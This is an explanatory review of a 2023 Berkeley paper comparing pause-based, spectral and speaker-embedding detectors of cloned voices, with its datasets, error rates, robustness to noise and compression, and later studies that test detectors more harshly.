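# Barrington, Barua, Koorma and Farid (2023) on detecting cloned voices

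## The paper, its origin and its recordings

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a specific person. In July 2023 Sarah Barrington, Romit Barua, Gautham Koorma and Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, published a comparison of three methods for telling a clone from a genuine recording. One method uses six hand-designed measures of pauses and loudness, another uses generic statistics of the sound spectrum, and the third uses the output of a neural network that Nvidia built to recognise speakers. The authors tested all three on the voice of one woman and on a mixed group of speakers, and degraded some recordings with noise and compression to see how much this reduced accuracy. The neural network had the lowest error rates, between 0% and 4% on clean recordings. The pause and loudness measures, which are the easiest for a person to understand and check, did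 worst.

### Voice cloning in early 2023

The most important synthesis engine (the system that generates a synthetic clip) in the paper came from ElevenLabs, a start-up that opened a beta version of its service in January 2023. A user uploaded a few minutes of someone's voice, typed any text, and received audio of that voice reading it. At first, anonymous users could do this for free. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023) reported that within weeks people were sharing fake clips of Hillary Clinton, Bill Gates and Emma Watson, along with a doctored video in which President Biden seemed to attack transgender people. ElevenLabs then limited cloning to users who gave payment details, but this did not affect free and open-source alternatives. The Associated Press used one free online model to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes.

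The authors motivate their work with news reports of fraud and political fakery, some of which are much firmer than others on whether a voice was cloned. NHPR's *That panicky call from a relative?* (2023) relayed a warning from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about callers who imitate a relative in trouble and ask for money. The article also listed earlier cases: a 2019 demand for $243,000 by scammers posing as an energy executive, a Hong Kong bank manager tricked with a cloned voice into making large transfers in 2020, and at least eight older Canadians who lost a total of $200,000 in an apparent cloning scam. The FTC could not estimate how many reports of such scams it had received.

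One of the least certain of the stories is Karimi's *‘Mom, these bad men have me’*, about Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother who answered a call in January 2023 and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, then a man demanding $1 million. Her daughter was safe in bed. DeStefano believes the callers had cloned the girl's voice, but the police had not verified that the callers used AI. Farid, whom Karimi interviewed, said that someone could make a reasonably good clone with less than a minute of audio, for as little as $5 a month. He also said that, as far as he knew, the software of the time could not produce the emotional range of a terrified child, though he would not rule it out.

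Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes a case in which the voice was certainly cloned. The reporter, Joseph Cox, recorded about five minutes of his speech, had ElevenLabs clone it, and played the clone to the telephone banking system of Lloyds Bank in Britain, which lets customers identify themselves by voice. The system rejected the clone several times, but let him in after he adjusted it, partly by having the software read longer passages so that the rhythm sounded more natural. He also had to give his date of birth. The experiment is good evidence that the attack was possible in early 2023, but it doesn't show that such attacks were common, and Lloyds said it had not seen anyone defraud its customers this way.

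The political example is a recording that spread in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, in which Biden appears to say privately that "all the money is gone". In *Audio clip of President Joe Biden talking about bank collapse is fake*, Settles (2023) reported an analysis by Hafiz Malik, a forensics researcher at the University of Michigan. Malik found a frequency of 10 hertz, whereas an adult voice in conversation lies between about 80 and 255 hertz. He also noted the absence of the audible breath that Biden takes before speaking. In *Fake audio of Biden warning ‘all the money is gone’*, Thalen reported that Farid called the cadence "highly regular" and atypical of natural speech. The paper's pause measures try to quantify something very close to this.

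Malik thought a low-grade tool had made that clip, and a careful listener could tell it was fake. Better clones are much harder to detect by ear. CITRIS's *UC Berkeley team combats deepfakes with data-driven solution* describes later work by Barrington, Farid and their colleague Emily Cooper, in which people recognised a fake voice as fake only about 60% of the time.

### Marking speech at the source, or examining it afterwards

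In the active approach to detecting cloned voices, the maker of a synthesis engine embeds an imperceptible watermark in everything the engine produces, so that software designed to detect the watermark can recognise the clips later. The Berkeley group took the passive approach, which looks for traces of synthesis in a recording of unknown origin.

A watermark is strong evidence that a clip is synthetic, but its absence shows very little, because the clip may come from an engine whose maker never added one. The people most likely to misuse a clone have every reason to pick such an engine. ElevenLabs' safeguard had the same limit, since the company said it could trace any audio it had generated back to the user, which doesn't help with audio from other sources. Passive detection needs nobody's cooperation, but the traces it relies on differ from engine to engine and may fade as engines improve,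 so a detector that works this year could fail on next year's clones. Barrington and her colleagues want both methods, and they urge synthesis companies to adopt watermarks while conceding that these are not a complete solution.

(There is a defence that needs no signal processing at all. The FTC told people not to trust the voice, and to call the relative and check the story.)

A passive detector can be built for one person or for everyone. A single-speaker detector learns from real and cloned speech of one person, so it can pick up speech habits that a cloning engine fails to copy. Each person needs their own set of recordings and a newly trained detector, which is practical for a president but not for every teenager whose voice might be cloned to deceive a parent over the phone. A multi-speaker detector trains on many voices and should work whoever is speaking. It has to find what clones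 have in common, without knowing how the supposed speaker normally sounds.

### From student project to workshop paper

Barrington, Barua and Koorma began the work as their final master's project at Berkeley's School of Information. Farid, a professor there who specialises in digital forensics, says in a UC Berkeley news story that he was wrong to tell the students not to worry about fake audio when they approached him in early spring 2022. He told them that cloning was "just not very good" and would stay that way for a while.

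The project first appeared in public as "Deep Fake Fingerprint". In February 2023 the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open-source technology for public benefit, and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) invited entries for open-source tools against false and misleading information. They chose nine of the 99 entries, including the Berkeley team's. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Hope in Action* lists it in the "concept" category, so the method was still in development when it was chosen. The team planned to use short snippets of a person's speech to build a pipeline, specific to that person, for checking whether new clips were authentic. World leaders and other public figures were the obvious first users. The team intended to submit the work to a forensics conference, then test its robustness more rigorously and prepare it for production.

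UNDP (2023) announced the nine choices on 24 May, at the start of the Nobel Prize Summit in Washington, where the organisers showcased them. Each received US$5,000. The Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Government of Norway supported the initiative. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity also funded the research with a grant.

The fingerprint concept is a single-speaker detector. The authors had added the multi-speaker version by the time they posted their preprint in July 2023. Barrington has said that a version for the general public matters because cloning now threatens ordinary people as well as leaders and celebrities. She presented the work in Nuremberg in December 2023, at the Workshop on Information Forensics and Security of the IEEE, a professional association for engineers.

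### One woman's voice, real and cloned

For the single-speaker tests, the authors needed a lot of speech from one person, so they used *The LJ Speech Dataset*, which was already widely used by speech researchers. It contains 13,100 clips of Linda Johnson reading from seven non-fiction books. Each clip lasts one to ten seconds, and together they run about 24 hours. Johnson made the recordings in 2016 and 2017 for LibriVox, a volunteer audiobook project.

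The authors compared these with clones of Johnson's voice from several sources. About 13,000 clips came from ElevenLabs and about 13,000 more from Uberduck, another commercial speech service. The rest came from WaveFake, a public collection of synthetic speech, and are a rather different kind of fake.

In a typical text-to-speech system, one model turns the text into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A second model, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. Frank and Schönherr (2021), in *WaveFake*, mostly skipped the first stage. They computed spectrograms from Johnson's real recordings and used seven vocoders to rebuild the sound from them. Each rebuilt clip therefore matches a real recording in words and timing, and only the fine structure of its waveform is synthetic.

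This makes the WaveFake clips an unusual test of a detector. When ElevenLabs converts a typed sentence to speech, it generates the pauses and loudness itself, and these may differ from a human reader's. A vocoder working from Johnson's spectrogram copies her pauses and changes of loudness, so measures of those two features should show almost no difference. The remaining differences are small. Frank and Schönherr measured an average pitch of about 138 hertz in the real clips and between 131 and 136 in the rebuilt ones, with slightly less variation, and they found larger discrepancies at high frequencies. Listeners generally cannot hear these differences. However, the WaveFake clips are less like a real attack than the ElevenLabs ones, because a fraudster who wants Johnson to say something new has no recording of her saying it.

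WaveFake includes seven rebuilt versions of 13,100 clips, or about 91,700 recordings. Its published total of 117,985 also counts Japanese speech and 16,283 sentences from a full text-to-speech system. Barrington and colleagues sampled the seven vocoders' output down to the size of their other sets, which keeps WaveFake's recordings from far outnumbering those from the two commercial engines.

The real and fake clips have the same speaker, so a classifier cannot succeed by learning that one voice is real and another fake. This arrangement does not remove every shortcut, however. Johnson recorded on the built-in microphone of a MacBook Pro, and her clips include whatever that microphone and her room added to the sound, which a commercial engine may or may not reproduce. If it does not, a detector could score well by recognising the recording conditions, and would then do worse on Johnson speaking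 into a telephone.

### Many voices

The real half of the multi-speaker data comes from TIMIT, a corpus built for studying American English and testing speech recognition. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (1993) contains about five hours of speech from 630 speakers of eight dialects, each reading ten sentences. The sentences average just under three seconds, which leaves little room for pauses. Barrington and colleagues used 462 of the speakers, the number in the portion that researchers conventionally reserve for training (Ghosh, Honoré and colleagues, *TIMIT*, 2024).

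The synthetic half comes entirely from ElevenLabs and has eleven voices. Nine are ready-made voices that the service offers, and the other two are clones of Joe Biden's and Barack Obama's voices. The authors then balanced the two halves at 763 clips each.

The real and synthetic sets have the same number of clips but differ in most other respects. The real clips come from 462 speakers, while the synthetic clips use only eleven voices, with about 69 clips each. None of the eleven imitates anyone in TIMIT, and the real set has no genuine recordings of Biden or Obama. The real recordings are also decades old, whereas the synthetic ones were made with a modern engine. A classifier could separate the two sets by learning what synthesis sounds like, as intended, but it could also do so by learning the eleven voices or the sound of a Texas Instruments recording room. A low error rate on these clips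 doesn't show which of these it learned. The single-speaker data is narrower but better controlled.

### Splitting the clips and counting the errors

The authors used 60% of their clips to train the classifiers and 20% (the validation clips) to choose between settings, and held out the remaining 20% for the final test. This left 2,620 test clips of Johnson's real speech, but only about 153 real and 153 synthetic test clips in the multi-speaker data, where one extra mistake in either group changes that group's error rate by about two thirds of a percentage point.

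Their main measure is the equal error rate. A detector typically gives each clip a score, say from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the clip is more likely synthetic. Clips that score above a chosen threshold count as fake. Suppose the test has 100 real clips and 100 clones. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector might label one real clip as fake and miss 12 clones. At 0.3, it might miss only two clones but label 15 real clips as fake. At some threshold in between, perhaps 0.45, it labels five real clips as fake and misses five clones. The two kinds of error are then equally frequent, and the equal error rate is 5%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 0%.

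The equal error rate lets one compare detectors without having to agree on a threshold for each. But finding the threshold that balances the two kinds of error requires the test answers, and a bank or a newsroom has to set its threshold beforehand. A detector can score nearly every clone above nearly every real clip, and so have an equal error rate close to zero, yet still let many clones past because its working threshold is too high. It therefore helps that the authors also report accuracy separately for real and synthetic clips. For the task of naming which of several engines made a clip, they report only accuracy.

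The proportion of alarms that will be false depends on how rare clones are, so an equal error rate alone doesn't give it. If ten of 10,000 callers use a cloned voice, a detector with a 4% equal error rate will flag nine or ten of them, along with about 400 honest customers. A bank would probably choose a stricter threshold for raising an alarm and accept that more clones get through.

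## The three detectors and their results on clean recordings

Each of the three detectors first reduces a clip to a fixed list of numbers, called features. A classifier then learns which combinations of features distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. Barrington and her colleagues used the same two kinds of classifier for every set of features, so differences between the detectors' results mainly reflect the features.

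One of the classifiers, logistic regression, is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Increasing a feature can only move the score in one direction, so if more pauses make a clip look real, even more pauses make it look more real. The other classifier, a random forest, combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the clip, such as whether pauses fill more than 20% of it. A forest can therefore learn that a middle range is normal and that both extremes are suspicious.

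### Pauses and loudness

The team developed the perceptual features by looking at waveforms. According to UC Berkeley, they noticed that real voices often had more pauses than synthetic ones and varied more in volume.

Barrington and colleagues count a pause wherever a rolling measure of the amplitude stays below 0.5% of the clip's maximum for at least 100 samples in a row. A recording at 16 kHz stores 16,000 samples, or amplitude values, per second, so 100 samples last 6.25 milliseconds. Four of the six features describe the pauses, including the share of the clip that they fill, and the other two describe the amplitude.

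A listener would not call 6.25 milliseconds a pause. A speaker briefly blocks the flow of air to pronounce a "k" or a "t", and that gap can be long enough to count if it is quiet enough. In a sample sentence from *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993), the closure before the "k" of "dark" lasts 540 samples, or about 34 milliseconds. The features may therefore mix breaks between phrases with gaps inside words. Background noise also affects them, because a steady hum louder than 0.5% of the clip's maximum would hide every pause.

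The authors designed these measures by comparing real TIMIT recordings with ElevenLabs speech. Pauses took up an average of 27.27% of each real clip (standard deviation 8.49 percentage points) and 13.57% of each synthetic one (standard deviation 6.56). The p-value for this difference is tiny, so chance would almost never produce such a gap if the two kinds of speech had the same average. But the p-value concerns averages over hundreds of clips, while a detector has to classify one clip at a time, and individual clips vary a lot.

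By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, a detector that used only this measure would call about 18% of real clips fake and accept about 18% of fakes as real. If both sets of percentages follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the threshold that makes the two error rates equal lies the same number of standard deviations from each average. The averages are 13.70 points apart and the standard deviations add up to 15.05, so the threshold is 13.70 / 15.05 = 0.91 standard deviations from each, at about 19.5%. In a normal distribution, about 18% of values lie more than 0.91 standard deviations from the average on any one side. The true distributions won't be exactly normal, but the estimate is compatible with the 13.1% equal error rate that all six features together reached on the multi-speaker data.

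It is less clear why the real clips have more pauses. UC Berkeley's explanation is that people use filler words and may move around or away from the microphone while recording. Neither habit fits TIMIT very well, because its speakers read set sentences, and LDC, which distributes the corpus, describes the main microphone as head-mounted, so it moved with the speaker.

Some of the difference may come from the silence before the first word and after the last. In the sample sentence, these silences last 0.47 and 0.18 seconds, together 17% of the recording, though one file can't establish what is typical of TIMIT. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, explain that text-to-speech systems usually produce no silence at either end, because developers trim it from the training recordings. They found that this had distorted ASVspoof 2019, a widely used benchmark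 for detecting fake speech. A small neural network given only the length of the opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. Barrington and colleagues' pause rule counts silence at the ends of an untrimmed clip as pauses, just like hesitations mid-sentence, so a low pause percentage may partly reflect how closely the recording was trimmed.

### Spectral statistics

The authors extracted the spectral features with openSMILE, an open-source library for analysing audio. It tracks many acoustic quantities through a clip and summarises each with statistics such as the mean, the standard deviation and regression coefficients that describe the trend. This gives 6,373 numbers per clip, and the authors kept the 20 most important.

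Reducing the features to 20 matters most for the multi-speaker data, which has only about 916 training clips. The full set has seven times as many features as there are clips, so a linear classifier can usually fit its training data perfectly by using accidental differences that do not recur in new recordings. It is much less able to do this with 20 features.

These features are harder to interpret than the pause measures. An engineer can look up what each of the 20 statistics measures, but would have difficulty explaining to a jury why a trend in part of the spectrum suggests that a voice is fake.

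### A network trained to recognise speakers

The learned features come from TitaNet, a network that Koluguri, Park and Ginsburg (2021) trained on almost 3,400 hours of speech to tell 16,681 speakers apart. The software first converts the audio into a mel spectrogram, which measures the sound in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. Layers of filters then pick out patterns in these values, and a pooling layer combines the whole clip into a summary, giving some moments more weight than others. The summary is the same size however long the clip is. Another layer compresses it to 192 numbers, called the embedding. During training, a final layer turns the embedding into a score for each speaker.

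The training procedure treats each embedding as a direction in a 192-dimensional space. It adjusts the network until embeddings of the same person's voice point in nearly the same direction, with an extra margin between different people. After training, the last layer is no longer needed. To check whether two clips come from the same person, even someone not in the training data, one measures the angle between their embeddings. On a standard test of this task, the largest version of TitaNet had an equal error rate of 0.68%.

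Barrington and colleagues trained their classifiers on the 192 numbers to separate real speech from fake. An ideal speaker-recognition network would give Linda Johnson and a perfect clone of her the same embedding, so the classifiers can only succeed if the clone fails to reproduce something about her voice, or if the embedding also retains information unrelated to who is speaking.

### Equal error rates

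With logistic regression, the three sets of features gave these equal error rates:

| Synthetic speech | Learned | Spectral | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Johnson's voice | 0.0% | 0.5% | 24.9% |
| Uberduck, Johnson's voice | 0.1% | 1.1% | 47.2% |
| WaveFake, Johnson's voice | 3.3% | 19.7% | 48.5% |
| ElevenLabs, many speakers | 0.0% | 3.0% | 13.1% |

The perceptual features do little better than chance on WaveFake, which is expected because its clips keep Johnson's original timing and changes of loudness. They do almost as badly on Uberduck's clips, though the same explanation may not apply there. Perhaps Uberduck built its Johnson voice from the same public recordings and its model picked up her pacing. The accuracy of a detector based on pauses depends heavily on which engine made the clip.

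WaveFake is also the hardest set for the learned features, perhaps because of how TitaNet processes sound. A vocoder generates audio from a mel spectrogram, and TitaNet begins by converting that audio back into one. The developers of HiFi-GAN, one of the seven vocoders, trained it partly to minimise the difference between the mel spectrograms of its output and of the original recording. A vocoder that did this perfectly would leave TitaNet almost nothing to detect. Frank and Schönherr found that their simpler classifiers did better with evenly spaced frequency bands than with mel bands, which blur the high frequencies where many of the vocoders' traces lie.

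The 3.3% on WaveFake is more convincing than the 0.0% on ElevenLabs because the rebuilt clips keep Johnson's words and timing, along with much of the sound of her room and microphone, which the spectrograms carry over. A classifier that can tell these clips from the originals must be using something that the vocoder added or lost.

The authors also trained detectors on clips from several engines at once. With the learned features, the equal error rate stayed at about 4% or less, but performance generally fell as the mix of engines became more diverse. They found the same pattern in engine identification, in which the classifier decides whether a clip is real and, if not, which engine made it. This is harder than spotting a fake, but they think it could help investigators trace the source of a disinformation campaign.

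Replacing logistic regression with a random forest helped the spectral features but not the learned ones. In the multi-speaker test, the error rate fell from 3.0% to 1.6% with the spectral features and went from 0.0% to 0.1% with the learned ones. A linear boundary seems to be enough to separate real from fake speech using the learned features, whereas the spectral features seem to need a more complicated one.

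With the learned features, the forest had a low equal error rate but a poorly placed threshold. It correctly classified every real clip but only 92.3% of the synthetic ones.

### The multi-speaker result

The spectral features did worse on the multi-speaker task than on the single-speaker one, as one would expect. The perceptual features did much better on many speakers, with an error rate of 13.1%, compared with 24.9% for ElevenLabs clones of Johnson.

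This may be partly because the authors designed the perceptual features on the same TIMIT and ElevenLabs data that they later used to test them. They chose measures that visibly separated these clips, so they were likely to get a good result on them. Training the classifier on separate clips does not remove this advantage. The 24.9% on Johnson's voice is probably a better guide to how the pause measures would perform on a new person.

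The test is also small. A detector with a true error rate of 2% would still classify 153 clips without a mistake about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on the 153 or so test clips of each kind can't rule out a rate near 2%. Barrington et al. may have averaged over several random splits, because they report 99.9% accuracy on real clips for the learned features with logistic regression, and a single mistake in 153 would give 99.3%. Averaging would tighten the limit somewhat. The calculation also assumes that the clips are independent, but all the synthetic ones come from just eleven voices. Critics have also pointed out that the same speakers may appear in both the training and test clips.

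A larger test of the same kind would not remove the difference in recording conditions. The TIMIT speakers sat in a sound booth with a Sennheiser headset microphone, and the ElevenLabs clips never passed through that equipment. This difference could explain the 0.0% if a speaker embedding keeps enough information about the recording conditions. *TitaNet* added simulated room echoes to its training data, which should have taught the network to ignore some of that information.

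Studies of other speaker embeddings give mixed evidence on whether they encode recording conditions. *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors* (2019) tested whether a classifier could use an older kind of embedding to identify which of 848 recording sessions a clip came from. The classifier was right 45% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Some of that success must come from recognising the speaker, since most of the mistakes confused two sessions with the same person. *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022) concluded that the embeddings it examined held little information about the acoustic scene. The learned features may therefore partly reflect TIMIT's microphone and booth, but this is unproven.

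Silence is another possible shortcut for neural networks. When Müller and colleagues trained one on ordinary clips and then trimmed the silence from the ends of the test clips, its equal error rate rose from about 7% to 35%. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, ran a similar test on a design closer to the Berkeley one. They trained a small classifier on the output of WavLM, a general-purpose speech network that they left unchanged. Trimming only the test clips raised the error rate by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on which WavLM layer they used. The effect may differ in size for TitaNet, which is a different network with a different purpose. But the result shows that a classifier can learn to rely on silence even when the underlying network wasn't trained to detect fakes.

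### Engines outside the training data

The authors conclude from their mixed-engine results that detectors can generalise across synthesis architectures, although performance generally declines as the architectures become more varied. Their experiments support the narrower claim that one classifier can cover several engines if it was trained on examples from all of them, because they never tested a detector on an engine left out of its training data.

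Frank and Schönherr showed in 2021 that this can make a large difference. They trained RawNet2, a neural network that works directly on the waveform, on clips from a single vocoder called MelGAN. Its equal error rate was 0.1% on other MelGAN clips, but 49% on clips from a closely related vocoder and 53% on clips from HiFi-GAN, about the same as guessing. Training on more vocoders helped a lot. When they trained on six of their seven vocoders and tested on the seventh, the error rate ranged from 0.8% to 19.6%, depending on which one they left out.

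Barrington and colleagues could have run the same experiment on their own recordings, for instance by training on Uberduck and WaveFake and testing on ElevenLabs. TitaNet's embeddings may well generalise better than RawNet2, because TitaNet was trained on thousands of voices and was never tuned to one engine's flaws. But a low error rate on familiar engines is not evidence of this. Other researchers later tested it more directly.

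### Interpretability and accuracy

Barrington et al. present the three methods as a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, with the spectral statistics in the middle. They find interpretable features attractive but consider learned features clearly better at telling real speech from fake.

Interpretability makes it easier to find a detector's flaws, as well as to explain its verdict to a court. The pause rule is simple enough that anyone can see that silence at the ends of a file might affect it, and can trim the files to check. None of TitaNet's 192 numbers has an obvious meaning, so a similar flaw there would be much harder to notice.

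The authors did not combine the three sets of features because the learned features performed so much better than the others. Combining can help when the sets are more evenly matched. In *Towards robust audio spoofing detection* (2019), Balamurali, Lin and colleagues studied replay attacks, in which an impostor plays a recording of the genuine speaker. Their hand-designed and learned features each gave an equal error rate of about 12%. A system that used both reached 10.8%, but it also had extra training data, which may account for some of the gain. In the Berkeley study, combining features could hardly have improved the results on ElevenLabs clips, where the learned features already made almost no errors. The WaveFake results left more room for improvement, but the pause measures would probably have added little there, since they did barely better than chance.

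## Tests on degraded recordings and against ElevenLabs' own detector

Few recordings reach an investigator unaltered. Phone networks and messaging apps compress speech to save bandwidth, callers speak in noisy places, and a forger may degrade a clone on purpose to hide traces of synthesis. Forensic researchers call all of this laundering, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Compression is a particular worry because a codec, the software that compresses and restores audio, saves space partly by discarding detail that listeners won't miss, and many traces of synthesis lie in such detail.

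### Noise and compression on Johnson's voice

Barrington and colleagues repeated their single-speaker tests on laundered clips. They divided the real and synthetic recordings into four equal groups. They left one group untouched, added Gaussian noise (a steady hiss) to another, re-encoded a third in AAC (a common compressed format), and applied both treatments to the fourth. Because real and synthetic clips went through the same processing, a classifier could not use hiss or compression to identify the fakes.

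Each noisy clip had a random signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) between 10 and 80 decibels. At 10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and every further 10 decibels multiplies that ratio by ten. The AAC files used 64, 127 or 196 kilobits per second. With logistic regression, the equal error rates before and after laundering were:

| Synthetic speech | Learned | Spectral | Perceptual |
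|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 0.0% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 6.7% | 24.9% → 36.6% |
| Uberduck | 0.1% → 6.3% | 1.1% → 17.3% | 47.2% → 46.7% |
| WaveFake | 3.3% → 13.9% | 19.7% → 34.4% | 48.5% → 49.4% |
| ElevenLabs and Uberduck | 0.2% → 6.2% | 4.2% → 21.3% | 37.9% → 43.1% |
| All three | 3.6% → 13.2% | 15.9% → 28.2% | 42.1% → 44.8% |
| Average of the five rows | 1.4% → 8.9% | 8.3% → 21.6% | 40.1% → 44.1% |

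The spectral features lost the most accuracy, which did not surprise the authors, since noise and re-encoding both distort a wide range of frequencies. The perceptual features changed least on average, but only because their accuracy was already low. On ElevenLabs clips, where they had worked moderately well, their error rate rose by nearly 12 percentage points, probably because hiss hides pauses.

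Other researchers have since looked for explainable measures that compression affects less. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) examines four statistics of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, but offers them as a diagnostic aid, not a standalone detector.

With a random forest, the 20 spectral statistics and TitaNet's learned features had the same error rate, 4.1%, on laundered ElevenLabs clips. The spectral statistics were much worse on Uberduck (13.6% against 5.5%) and WaveFake (23.1% against 15.3%), so an investigator who did not know which engine to expect would still prefer the learned features.

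Engine identification also became less reliable. For logistic regression on the learned features, with all three sources of synthetic speech, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 89.8% on synthetic clips and from 97.3% to 83.1% on real clips. The classifier attributed about one real clip in six to a synthesis engine.

### How demanding the test was

*Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* describes its learned features in the abstract as "reasonably robust to adversarial laundering". "Reasonably robust" seems fair for ElevenLabs clips, where the detector misclassified about one in 20, but generous for WaveFake, where it misclassified about one in seven. The word "adversarial" is harder to defend, because the authors applied random amounts of two ordinary kinds of degradation, whereas an adversary would look for whatever fools the detector best.

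Much of that degradation was slight, and a quarter of the clips had none. If the detector still made no mistakes on the untouched ElevenLabs clips, its error rate on the others must have been about 6.5% to give 4.9% overall. Much of the noise would be barely audible. At an SNR of 40 decibels, the noise has one ten-thousandth of the speech's power, and more than half of the SNR range lies above that. Only about one noisy clip in seven, or 7% of the whole set, had an SNR below 20 decibels.

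The compression was light too. An uncompressed 16-bit recording at 16 kHz takes 256 kilobits per second, and even the strongest AAC compression kept a quarter of that. AMR-WB, a codec for mobile calls, uses between 6.6 and 23.85 kilobits per second. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) tested seven detectors at several bitrates and found that the difference matters a great deal. On one set of recordings, XLS-R-2B, a large detector, had an equal error rate of 1.0% without compression and 1.1% at 96 kilobits per second with conventional codecs. At 12 kilobits per second, its equal error rate was 35.7%.

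The Berkeley classifiers had probably also trained on laundered clips. The authors describe laundering their datasets, not just the test portion, so the training clips would have had the same mixture of hiss and AAC. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, measured how much training on degraded speech can help. They passed speech through six codecs for mobile and internet calls and simulated the loss of up to 20% of the data packets. The codecs alone raised the equal error rates of three existing detectors by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and packet loss generally raised them further. When the researchers trained detectors on speech degraded in the same ways, these increases almost disappeared.

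If the Berkeley classifiers did have this help, the 7.5-point average rise in the learned features' error rate is striking. One possible reason is that Shi and colleagues retrained their detectors end to end, while the Berkeley group retrained only the small classifier that works on TitaNet's embeddings. If the embedding of a noisy clip no longer contains a trace of synthesis, no classifier can recover it. Or hiss may have masked the faint sound of Johnson's room and microphone, a cue that may have helped the detector on clean clips. The published figures can't settle this. They pool the four groups, so they don't even show whether noise or compression raised the error rate more.

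Barrington et al. did not test the effects of reverberation, background speech or replay (playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again). They also degraded only the single-speaker data, so the paper has no evidence of how well the multi-speaker detector would work on audio from a bad phone line.

### Harsher tests in 2025 and 2026

Reverberation can reduce some detectors' accuracy far more than one might expect from the Berkeley figures. In *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied 17 kinds of degradation to speech from ASVspoof 2019. The detector AASIST, which learns directly from waveforms, had an equal error rate of 0.8% on unmodified clips, 17.8% with background noise and 35.5% with simulated room echoes. For a version built on a network already trained on large amounts of speech, the rate rose from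 0.2% to only 1.7% with noise and 4.4% with echoes. TitaNet was also trained on a large collection of speech, with simulated echoes added, so the Berkeley detector might perform similarly well in a reverberant room. This is a guess by analogy, because TitaNet was trained for a different task.

Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that replay raised the equal error rate of the best of six detectors from 4.7% to 18.2%. *AT-ADD* (2026), a detection challenge, includes replayed audio, compressed audio, and audio from synthesis engines that are absent from the training data.

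The best evidence on how detectors handle unfamiliar recordings comes from the contest that Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*. Teams submitted detectors without access to the test recordings. The real speech came from 21 sources, such as podcasts, phone calls and old radio programmes, and the synthetic speech came from 13 engines. The organisers scored balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real clips accepted. Random guessing would score 0.5.

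The leading team, from the Politecnico di Milano, scored 0.87 on unmodified clips, 0.80 when the organisers had processed the fakes in ordinary ways, such as compression, and 0.66 when they had laundered them with car noise, reverberation or replay. Its detector accepted between 92% and 95% of real clips in all three tests, but the share of fakes it caught fell from 79% to 67% and then 39%. The team's first submission on unmodified clips scored 0.52, and the team reached 0.87 by trying again after seeing its scores.

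Gaussian noise with an SNR between 15 and 40 decibels, well inside the range the Berkeley group tested, lowered the team's balanced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.70. The Berkeley group found a much smaller loss on ElevenLabs clips, but balanced accuracy at a preset threshold is a stricter measure than an equal error rate, and the contest used many unfamiliar engines and voices.

Noise did less damage in a study of Johnson's own voice. Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, trained and tested ten detectors on her recordings and WaveFake's copies of them. On clean clips, nine of the ten had equal error rates below 1.3%. The researchers then applied 18 kinds of corruption, concentrating on levels at which the sound quality still scored as acceptable on an automatic measure. Most detectors still performed well with added noise,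 but edits and compression reduced accuracy much more. A short echo, for example, reduced one detector's accuracy from 98.7% to 55.8%, while another was still about 90% accurate.

The two studies probably disagree about noise because Li and colleagues, like the Berkeley group, tested detectors on a voice and vocoders the detectors had already learned. When noise hides some of the clues in a familiar fake, a detector may still have enough others. If so, the Berkeley laundering results are a reasonable guide only to protecting one well-recorded person against known engines.

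### Codecs that rebuild speech

Neural codecs leave traces of synthesis in genuine voice messages, a problem that did not come up in the Berkeley test. A conventional codec stores an approximation of the sound. In a neural codec, one network reduces the speech to a compact code and another generates a new waveform from it, much as a vocoder does. Some synthesis engines use the same kind of network for their final step.

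Abdullah and colleagues put both real and fake speech through seven neural codecs. The seven detectors they tested had an average equal error rate of 28.67% on the processed speech. The worst affected were detectors trained on real speech that a codec had rebuilt and that was labelled "fake". One of these was XLS-R-2B, whose average error rate rose to 51.2%, no better than guessing, on recordings where it had been 1.0% before the codecs were applied.

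In the SAFE contest, by contrast, neural codecs barely reduced the leading detector's performance, and two of them made fakes easier to detect. This is probably because the organisers processed only the fakes. A detector that treats codec traces as evidence of fakery would label those clips correctly, and no real clips had the same traces to trigger false alarms.

This is a problem for the Berkeley detectors trained on WaveFake, whose clips are also real speech that was rebuilt and labeled "synthetic". Such a detector might well classify Johnson's real voice as fake if she spoke over a line that used a neural codec. The paper's AAC test can't show whether this would happen, because AAC doesn't use a neural network to rebuild speech.

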